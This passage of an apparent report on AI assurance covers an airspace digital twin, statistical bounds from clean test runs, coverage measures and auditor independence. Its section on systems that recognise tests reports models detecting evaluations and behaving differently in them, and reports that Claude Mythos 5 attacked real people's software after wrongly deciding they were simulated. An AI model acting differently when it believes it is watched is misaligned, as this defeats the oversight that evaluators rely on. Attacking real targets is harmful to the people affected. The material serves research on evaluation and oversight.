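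The argument about data compares the records with what actually happened. Bluebird has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, and some can mislead. Two aircraft with the same callsign can look like one aircraft moving at an impossible speed, and a filter would then throw out good data. The recording system sometimes logs "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. Listening to all the radio recordings would take far too long, so the team uses radar tracks to see when each pilot started to descend and corrects the label.

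For the argument about the virtual environment, the team compares replayed flights with the cleaned data. A replay involves no prediction, so any discrepancy must come from how the twin represents aircraft, wind and instructions. For example, the twin divides time into six-second steps, and the team can measure how much error that adds.

The third argument relies on comparing the trajectory predictor with the replay. It has to hold for each kind of flight as well as on average, since a predictor could be accurate overall but inaccurate for one type of aircraft. The full case therefore has separate claims for climbs, descents and cruising, and for each common aircraft type within each of those phases.

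The fourth argument is about the AI agents. Messages between agent and twin have to arrive complete and correctly timed, preferably within one six-second radar update. The twin has to score the agents on measures such as separation and fuel burn, and show their plans in a form that a human controller can assess. Some of these claims are more about the agents than the twin. An agent's good score in the twin is not evidence that the twin is faithful, because interpreting the score already depends on the twin being faithful.

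The chain has a weakness because only its first argument deals directly with the real airspace. If the cleaned data are wrong, the replay can still match the data and the predictor can still match the replay, but all three will be wrong.

Keane and colleagues report that the twin doesn't yet support holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while they wait, or conditional instructions, such as a change of speed 12 miles before a certain point. If a controller tells a pilot to fly at a given speed or faster, the twin treats this as an order to fly at exactly that speed. The team removes emergency, military and police flights from the data, and hasn't yet added unexpected events such as storms to the generated scenarios.

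An agent's score in this twin is therefore not evidence of how the agent would handle traffic that has to hold, however many hours the test ran. A bounded claim about the agent would have to exclude such traffic explicitly. The speed simplification is harder to judge, because it may be harmless when aircraft are far apart but removes some of the variation that makes a stream of aircraft at different speeds difficult to manage.

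They also assume for now that it is possible to assure the twin separately from the agents, but concede that an agent and the twin together might behave in ways that nobody could predict from examining each alone. They do not yet claim that the twin "has been assured for its intended use case". The document sets out the evidence they need and the thresholds it must reach, which makes it more useful as an example because a reader can see what evidence is still missing.

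### Simulated flights against recorded ones

Some of the evidence is in. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, took a week of real traffic from July 2019. They started each simulated aircraft from its recorded position, gave it the recorded instructions and measured how far it departed from what the real aircraft did. They then repeated the exercise with BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance. The results for descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace, were:

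| Average error | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.8 | 23.0 |
| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 |

The twin's errors were 27% and 44% smaller than BADA's, so it meets the minimum requirement Keane and colleagues set, which was to beat BADA. That does not establish that the twin is accurate enough. If an aircraft's predicted rate of descent were off by 566 feet per minute for two minutes, the aircraft would be over 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the 1,000 feet of vertical separation controllers normally keep between aircraft.

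Nobody could remove all of that error, because controllers don't know an aircraft's mass or how its pilot likes to fly. The twin can instead generate many plausible descents for the same aircraft. It starts from BADA's physics and adds corrections to drag and airspeed, with random weights that it learned from past flights. The fairer question is then whether simulated descents vary in the same way as real ones. Let F(t) be the share of flights that have finished their descent by time t. Two common measures of the gap between twin and reality are:

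Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance = the largest value of | F_twin(t) − F_real(t) |

Wasserstein distance = the area between the two curves, ∫ | F_twin(t) − F_real(t) | dt

For the 737-800, Pepper and colleagues found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.158, which means that the simulated and real shares finished by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds, which is roughly the average shift needed to make the simulated finishing times match the real ones.

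The case does not yet establish whether 31.8 seconds is small enough. Keane and colleagues set no fixed threshold for these measures, and start by checking whether the curves look similar and whether the model is improving. This is a reasonable way to develop a model, but it leaves "sufficient" undefined at one of the points where the case most needs a definition. The team could base a threshold on the intended use, for example by shifting the simulated descents by half a minute and checking whether any agent's score changes.

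The test week also falls within July to September 2019, the period the predictor's training data came from. Even if the team kept the test flights out of that data, a good match in one summer is weak evidence about winter winds or about traffic several years later.

Pepper and colleagues also compared the twin with the simulator at NATS's training college. Trainees had worked through each of 31 exercises 32 times. The team fed the trainees' instructions into the twin at the times the trainees had given them, and compared the aircraft's positions every six seconds. Instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would barely affect the conflicts in an exercise. The average errors for all 31 exercises were well below both limits.

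This comparison supports the claim that the twin reproduces the college's exercises, which matters because the agents take a version of the same course. It isn't evidence about real aircraft, since both sides are simulations. The averages could also hide a few large errors. If two aircraft's positions were each wrong by 2.5 miles in opposite directions, the errors would add up to the entire 5-mile minimum separation. Keane and colleagues propose a stricter test that uses the largest error along each trajectory.

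### Systems that recognize the test

Unlike a rules-based air traffic agent, a language model can suspect that its aircraft are simulated, and it may behave differently as a result. A twin could then reproduce every flight to the meter and the second premise would still be false, because the agent's belief about its situation also affects the result.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by giving models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for chance.

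The evidence from late 2026 is about models during testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

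A model can consider whether it is being tested without reaching a conclusion or acting on one. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect on behavior. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity and scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where a score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, in direction or size. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results.

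A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the invoice agent copies an old reconciliation in 0.1% of the jobs it takes for tests and in 5% of those it takes for real. In the firm's test it recognizes nine jobs in ten as tests:

rate in the test = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

In use, it mistakes one job in ten for a test:

rate in use = 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.51%

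The first figure is within the firm's 1% limit and the second is far above it, even though the agent, the invoices and the scoring are the same. More test jobs would only make the estimate of the first figure, 0.59%, more precise.

Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, even when they often recognize the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared six models in a test of whether agents respect warnings with the same models in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Infobae also reports that the models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

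The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose substantially changed its success rate, in opposite directions. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the correlation, but the study covers only six models, and its test cases only approximately match real ones.

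If a model can recognize a test, a firm can't treat its score as a best case or a worst case without measuring the gap between the test and real use. The test may still support some weaker claims. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in a test of whether they respect warnings also tended to do better in real use. That test could therefore support a claim that one model respects warnings more often than another, even though it gives the wrong rate for both.

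Greater realism should narrow the gap, and both companies are trying to achieve it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes recorded coding sessions and has a new model continue from the same point, while a second language model simulates the software tools. This is close to a digital twin of a programmer's workplace and can fail in a similar way, because the model may notice if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

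OpenAI also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so its fidelity can fall even if nobody changes it. A team that tests language models therefore has to renew its evidence of realism whenever the model changes, whereas Bluebird's team can keep its evidence about the 737-800 for as long as airlines fly it in the same way.

The accounting firm could adapt Hsu and Arnesen's experiment by running the same jobs twice, once with a note that this is a test of whether the agent does fresh work, and once with a note that the results will go to suppliers that afternoon. A large difference in the agent's behavior would be a defeater for any claim about how it behaves in use, while a small one would be mildly reassuring, because the agent may not believe either note.

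Reading the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test has also become less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes at most. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning may also be able to recognize a test without mentioning it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic accepts that its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

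Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

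Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers against discounting a bad result on the grounds that the model thought nothing was at stake. They recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure, even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. Their case is strong, since a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake during a test could make the same mistake in real use.

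## How much do passed tests and coverage figures show?

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. Suppose the accounting firm runs its invoice agent on 50 jobs and finds no copied reconciliation. The agent may never copy, but an agent with a 1-in-50 chance of copying on each job would also produce this result about 36% of the time. The test is therefore only weak evidence against that rate of copying.

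### The bound after a run of passes

An upper bound shows how bad a system could be and still have a reasonable chance of passing. If each trial fails with probability p, and no trial affects another, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a confidence level c, the bound is the p at which that chance has fallen to 1 − c:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

upper bound = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

After 50 clean jobs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. For larger samples, the bound after n clean jobs is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 jobs it gives 6%.

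Turned around, the formula gives the number of clean trials that a claim needs. Srivastava lists the counts in the middle column:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

A firm that wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% needs 299 trials if it allows no failures and 473 if it allows one. It has to choose between the two in advance, because carrying on to 473 after a failure in the first 299 would give it two chances to pass.

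Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate usually means that a system with a worse rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs some view of which rates were likely before the test began.

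### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The formula above gives a one-sided bound, which limits only how high the failure rate could be. A two-sided interval also has a lower limit. It splits the 5% into 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher. For example, the refund agent's 13.7% after 25 clean trials was the upper limit of a two-sided interval, and the one-sided bound would be 11.3%.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided 95% bound can decide whether a system passes. Srivastava writes that 29 clean trials are enough for a failure-rate threshold of 10%, which is true of the one-sided bound (9.8%). The two-sided bound after 29 clean trials is 11.9%, and the tester needs 36 to bring it below 10%. Either method is defensible, as long as the firm picks one before it sees the results.

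Two-sided intervals are most useful when a result falls in the middle of the range. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95% interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer would be equally unusual if it were 65%. A rival agent that succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts would have an interval from 26% to 88%. Ten attempts each give a buyer little reason to prefer one agent to the other, even though the second succeeded twice as often.

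### Trials that are not independent

These calculations are only as reliable as the assumptions that the trials are independent and that they come from the conditions of use. AI testers often violate independence by running the same scenario several times, which they do because a language model can respond differently each time.

Say the firm picks 30 jobs and runs each of them 10 times, with no failures. That is 300 results, but if a certain job never tempts the agent to copy, its tenth run adds almost nothing to its first. Survey statisticians have a correction for samples that come in clusters like this:

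effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next, and if ρ is 1, all ten runs of a scenario always have the same result.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample from 300 runs | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
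| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The bounds in the last column are approximate, since the correction was designed for averages. A bigger problem is that a test with no failures gives no estimate of ρ, because it takes a few failures to see whether they cluster in the same scenarios. Unless the firm has an estimate from earlier tests, it is safer to count jobs and report a bound of 9.5%. If the firm had run 300 different jobs once each, it could have reported 1%.

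Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao describe a system's "failure region", the set of inputs that make it fail. Inputs in real use often change gradually, so a system that wanders into the region may stay there for a while. They model this with two numbers, the long-run failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The chance of n passes in a row is then:

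(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

A system that fails 1% of the time will pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time if its failures are independent. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another on the next test, the figure is 73%. If that chance is 100%, the system either always fails or never does, so it is exactly as likely to pass 300 tests as to pass one.

An AI agent could easily behave like this. If it misreads the ledger's layout at the start of a session, it may get every job in that session wrong. A firm that tested it in only three long sessions would then have evidence closer to three trials than to 300. Salako and Zhao analysed the example of a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming that trials are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". They propose that assessors state how much they doubt the assumption, then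 calculate the lowest confidence compatible with that doubt.

The other assumption, about the conditions of use, is just as easy to break. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in one environment. The same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another. A random sample of last year's invoices meets the assumption as long as this year's are similar, but a set of jobs picked because they looked interesting does not, even if there are 10,000.

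### Attacks that a tester chose

Security tests are an extreme case of picking jobs because they look interesting. In the refund agent's test, 3 of the 20 planted notes worked, which gives an exact confidence interval of 3% to 38%. That interval is hard to interpret because a confidence interval assumes the trials were a random sample from some population, and the testers wrote these 20 notes themselves. With the same agent, the number of successes might have been 0 if the notes had been cruder or 15 if they had been better.

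Srivastava breaks down the expected loss from misuse in a way that shows what is missing:

expected loss = P(someone attempts it) × P(the attempt succeeds) × average severity of a success

The test provides evidence only about the middle term, and only for attacks the testers thought of. The first term is unstable because attackers respond to the system and its controls. They also choose their attacks and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Once one works, the attacker will presumably repeat it, so the share of attempts that succeed in use could rise from zero to nearly all within hours.

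Chosen attacks can still support useful claims. One successful attack proves that the weakness exists. Testers can also run the same attacks with and without a safeguard. In an invented example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 attacks (30%) cause harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 (1.25%) does with it, which suggests that the safeguard stops about 96% of the harm. More cautiously, Srivastava divides the upper limit on the harm rate with the safeguard by the lower limit on the rate without it and gets 0.41, so the data support a reduction of at least 59%. The comparison is fair only if the safeguard is the only difference between the two sets of tests.

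### Failure rates too low to test

The trial counts in the table above grow tenfold each time the permitted failure rate falls tenfold, and some industries permit only very low rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft computer that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at the same time would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

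Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also showed that two apparent ways around the problem don't work. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

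The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Proving that a particular set of versions fails independently enough to reach the required reliability would take as much testing as proving that reliability directly.

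Developers who use one AI model to check another face the same difficulty. Srivastava gives the example of two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 2% of the time. Without evidence of independence, the figure could be anything from 0% to 10%, and two models with similar training data are unlikely to fail independently.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. They set it aside because flight computers handle ten inputs a second or more. The exception may not help much with an AI agent that makes one important decision a month, because somebody would still have to judge whether each test decision was right, and judging a decision may take far longer than making it.

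Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They calculated the probability that a program will survive a further t hours, given that it has already run for t₀ hours without failing and that the assessor knows nothing else about it:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. That target is not excessive, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

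Knowing more about the program helps only to a limited extent. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n projects that used it, and there is no other evidence about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 92%, which is far too low to support a claim about one-in-a-billion failures. Littlewood and Strigini therefore favoured designing the surrounding system so that it does not need ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidance of the time took this approach, and under it a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

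Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that the basic message still held. They objected to readers who attributed a fixed numerical limit to them, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they argued that this only moves the doubt to whether the test equipment and the scoring can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the firm's script misses every copied reconciliation, running another million simulated jobs will not reduce that chance.

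### Adding what was known before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and ignoring that knowledge seems wasteful. But if their starting assumptions are generous, the conclusion can depend mostly on those assumptions rather than on the test results. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem by having assessors state only a few beliefs that they can defend, then using the least favourable assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

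Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal, a failure rate ε that is stricter than the bound b the assessor wants to claim. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt sits just above b, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. After n clean miles:

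confidence that the rate is below b = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Using the ordinary method, RAND Corporation researchers calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues got 69 million miles for an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for one who starts out only 10% confident of it.

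The same formula works for more modest claims. Suppose the accounting firm wants to show that its agent copies in fewer than 1% of jobs, and the engineering goal was 0.1%. If the firm is 90% confident before testing that the agent meets the goal, it needs 83 clean jobs. If it is only 10% confident, it needs 569. The ordinary method requires 299. No number of clean jobs would justify a claim stricter than 0.1%, because the firm offered no evidence for anything better.

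Much therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. A language model has no comparable system. The firm would have a much better case for high prior confidence if the agent had no permission to open old reconciliations, because the firm could check that permission directly.

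After deaths occur, the method can also require far more driving than the ordinary one. To show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues require 79 billion miles even for the assessor with 90% prior confidence, while the ordinary method requires 5 billion.

The assumptions that are least favourable for one quantity may be favourable for another, so a firm can't reuse a worst case calculated for a different quantity. If it wants a conservative estimate of the probability of operating for the next six months without a failure, for example, it needs the kind of result that Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive for future failure-free operation.

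Some logs record that a failure happened but not its type, which causes a related problem. A safety monitor in a car, for example, can fail by braking for no reason or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre go ahead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a pessimistic reading of such a log can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. For anyone who tests AI agents, this is a reason to record the type of each failure while that is still easy to do.

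### What coverage measures

A bound on the failure rate covers the whole mix of work, so it can miss a rare kind of job that the system gets wrong every time. If one invoice in 2,000 is of this kind, a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. Testers therefore also choose conditions deliberately and report what share of them they tested.

Coverage of an operating domain is the share of the stated range of conditions that the tests reached. To measure it, testers divide the range into cells, such as combinations of wind, altitude band and traffic level for an air traffic agent, and count the cells that contain at least one test. The percentage depends on whether they count every cell equally or weight each cell by its share of real flights. If the tests reach nine cells out of ten, but the tenth accounts for 40% of real flights, coverage is 90% by cells and 60% by flights.

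Situation coverage is the share of the listed kinds of situation that came up in the tests. A situation is the arrangement and behavior of the things around the system at a given moment, such as one aircraft climbing through another's level or a fast aircraft overtaking a slow one. A simulation could cover every combination of wind and traffic conditions without one aircraft ever overtaking another. Testers can't tell this from a count of simulated hours, so they have to search the logs for the situations they listed.

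Reaching a cell once shows very little about its failure rate. By the formula for clean trials, one pass gives an upper bound of 95%. If the firm had 992 clean jobs spread evenly over 16 cells, each cell would have 62 jobs and a bound of 4.7%. The bound for the whole set, with cells weighted equally, would be 0.3%. A standard correction that Srivastava includes would raise each cell's bound to about 9% so that all 16 hold together with 95% confidence.

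It is an open question whether deliberately chosen scenarios or ordinary use make the better test. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compared the two approaches for self-driving cars and found that neither is always better. They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario. Converting that probability into a failure rate on the road also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs there.

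### Sixteen tests for 1,024 combinations

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all combinations of a given size, such as pairs or triples of values, that appear in at least one test. Suppose the accounting firm lists five things that vary between invoices and gives each of them four values:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | PDF | Scan | Email text | Spreadsheet |
| Length | 1 line | 2–10 lines | 11–100 lines | Over 100 lines |
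| Sales tax | Standard | Reduced | Zero | Mixed |
| Error in the invoice | None | Wrong total | No order number | Duplicate |
| Supplier's account | Settled | Overdue | In credit | Disputed |

There are 4^5, or 1,024, possible combinations, but the firm can cover every pair of values with 16 tests. In the list below, each digit gives the value of one factor, in the order of the table. For example, 12234 is a PDF of 2 to 10 lines with reduced tax and no order number, from a supplier whose account is in dispute.

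| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11111 | 12234 | 13342 | 14423 |
| 21222 | 22143 | 23431 | 24314 |
| 31333 | 32412 | 33124 | 34241 |
| 41444 | 42321 | 43213 | 44132 |

Five factors with four values each form ten pairs of factors. Each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 combinations to cover. One test covers ten of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. The 16 tests in this list cover all 160 only because no combination is repeated.

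If the agent goes wrong whenever a duplicate invoice arrives from a supplier whose account is in credit, test 22143 will trigger the failure. If the agent fails only when that duplicate is a PDF, no test will trigger it, because the only test with that pair uses a scan. The 16 tests cover 160 of the 640 triples (ten sets of three factors, with 64 combinations each), or 25%, and 1.6% of the 1,024 full combinations. Since they also cover every pair, the firm could truthfully report its coverage as 100%, 25% or 1.6%, so a coverage figure is useless without the size of the combinations counted.

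The firm would need 64 tests to cover every triple. Whether that is worth four times the effort depends on how many conditions must coincide before the agent fails, which the firm usually doesn't know. A test can also miss a fault by chance. An agent that mishandles a certain pair 30% of the time will pass a single test of that pair 70% of the time, so the firm may do better to repeat the 16 tests several times before moving on to triples.

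Even if all 16 tests pass, they don't give a failure rate for ordinary work, because the firm chose them to be as different from each other as possible. A real week's post may be nearly all PDFs with standard tax. Even if the tests were a random sample, 16 passes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 17%.

All of these percentages are shares of a list that somebody wrote, so even 100% coverage does not show that the list is complete. Suppose the firm ran all 16 tests in the second week of the month, and later realizes that the time of the month might matter because the ledger is locked for part of the month-end close. If it adds the time of the month as a sixth factor with four values, its coverage of pairs falls from 100% to 75%, and its coverage of full combinations falls from 1.6% to 0.4%, though neither the tests nor the agent have changed.

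The values within a factor hide gaps in the same way. A test with a 120-line invoice counts as covering "over 100 lines", but a 9,000-line invoice might exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. Other factors are hard to vary even for a tester who thinks of them, such as whether the agent recognizes the work as a test. If it does so in all 16 jobs, the firm has tried only one value of that factor.

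## How independent was the challenge?

If the programmers who built the invoice agent also chose its test jobs and judged the results, any condition they didn't think of will be missing at every stage. The usual remedy is to hire an outsider, but the outsider may use questions that the model saw in training, or overlook the same things the programmers did.

A challenge can therefore be independent in three ways. The tester can be separate from the builder, the test material from the system's training and tuning, and one tester's blind spots from another's. Each of these tests of the invoice agent has one kind of independence and lacks the others:

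| Test | Separate tester? | Fresh material? | Different blind spots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside lab runs a public benchmark whose answers were in the model's training data | Yes | No | No, there is only one tester |
| One of the agent's programmers tests it on this week's invoices | No | Yes | No, there is only one tester |
| Two of its programmers, one trained in accounting and one in security, each look for failures in the jobs they used to tune the prompt | No | No | Mostly |

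A comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists 23 private hacking challenges that Anthropic used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Keeping the challenges private helps keep them out of training data, but they were not fully independent of Anthropic, which had developed them jointly with the security firm Irregular.

### Who the tester answers to

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives each safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Higher levels require the assessor to be more independent of the builders. Srivastava's R-BED similarly grades the independence of whoever produced each piece of evidence, from I0 to I3.

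| Who does the work | IEC 61508 | R-BED |
|---|---|---|
| The builders | Not enough at any level | I0 |
| Somebody else close by | An independent person is enough for SIL 1 and sometimes for SIL 2 | I1, a separate team in the same reporting line |
| A separate part of the company | An independent department is preferable for SIL 2 and sometimes enough for SIL 3 | I2, a function with its own reporting line |
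| A separate organization | Preferable for SIL 3 and compulsory for SIL 4 | I3, if it has no commercial dependence on the outcome |

The IEC entries follow the standard's 2010 edition, as reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*. Where the standard leaves a choice, the assessor should be more independent if the design is complex or novel, or if the company has little experience with similar designs. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), which is US government guidance for mining equipment, lists the same factors and adds a lack of service history. Several of these factors would apply to almost any AI agent.

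The two scales differ on large companies. A note to the IEC standard, which appears in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, allows a company to use an internal organization as its "independent organization" if that body has separate management and resources. An AI developer's own safety division could therefore assess a SIL 4 function, but its evidence would rate no higher than I2 under R-BED. According to Nunns's *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, is less rigid about separation and doesn't tie it to the SIL.

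R-BED has no level for a security company that tests a developer's models for a fee and hopes to do so again next year. Such a company is external but has a commercial interest in keeping its client happy. It doesn't qualify for I3, and the lower levels all describe people inside the developer. This is probably the most common kind of outside tester, so a record should describe the relationship in words as well as giving a level.

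Srivastava also warns that independence matters when judging evidence but doesn't make the evidence correct. An outsider with no stake in the result can still run a bad test.

### Access, payment and publication

Outsiders often know too little about the system to test it well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, so they take into account the auditors' time and access as well as their independence.

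| Level | Time and access | Main safeguards for independence |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly sending queries to the model | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Waiting periods for people who move between auditor and developer, and income from varied clients |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models and training data | Somebody other than the audited company pays |
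| AAL-4 | Continuous, with inspections at short notice | Several separately chosen teams that share no dependencies |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-1 accepts most of what the company says without checking it. After three weeks, the auditor might truthfully report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. But it could have missed abilities that take more skill to draw out, and it would have little chance of discovering a second system that the company hadn't mentioned. This auditor would rank as high on the IEC scale as one with years of full access, because the scale covers only separation.

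Payment can compromise an auditor's independence even when the fee does not depend on the findings, because the auditor still hopes for next year's contract. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors who specialize in frontier AI could stay below such a limit, because there are so few possible clients. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make assessors less dependent on any one developer, though the industry would still be paying them.

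A developer that controls publication can mislead readers even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a system has a serious flaw that any one assessor has a 30% chance of missing. The developer hires five assessors and can publish whichever report it likes. If their misses are independent, there is about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) that at least one report misses the flaw. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential information. A reader of a favorable report therefore needs to know how many other assessments the developer commissioned and whether the assessor could have published a bad result.

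### Questions the system has already seen

Test questions can leak into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and had to keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the correct answer, and none of it had been in the input.

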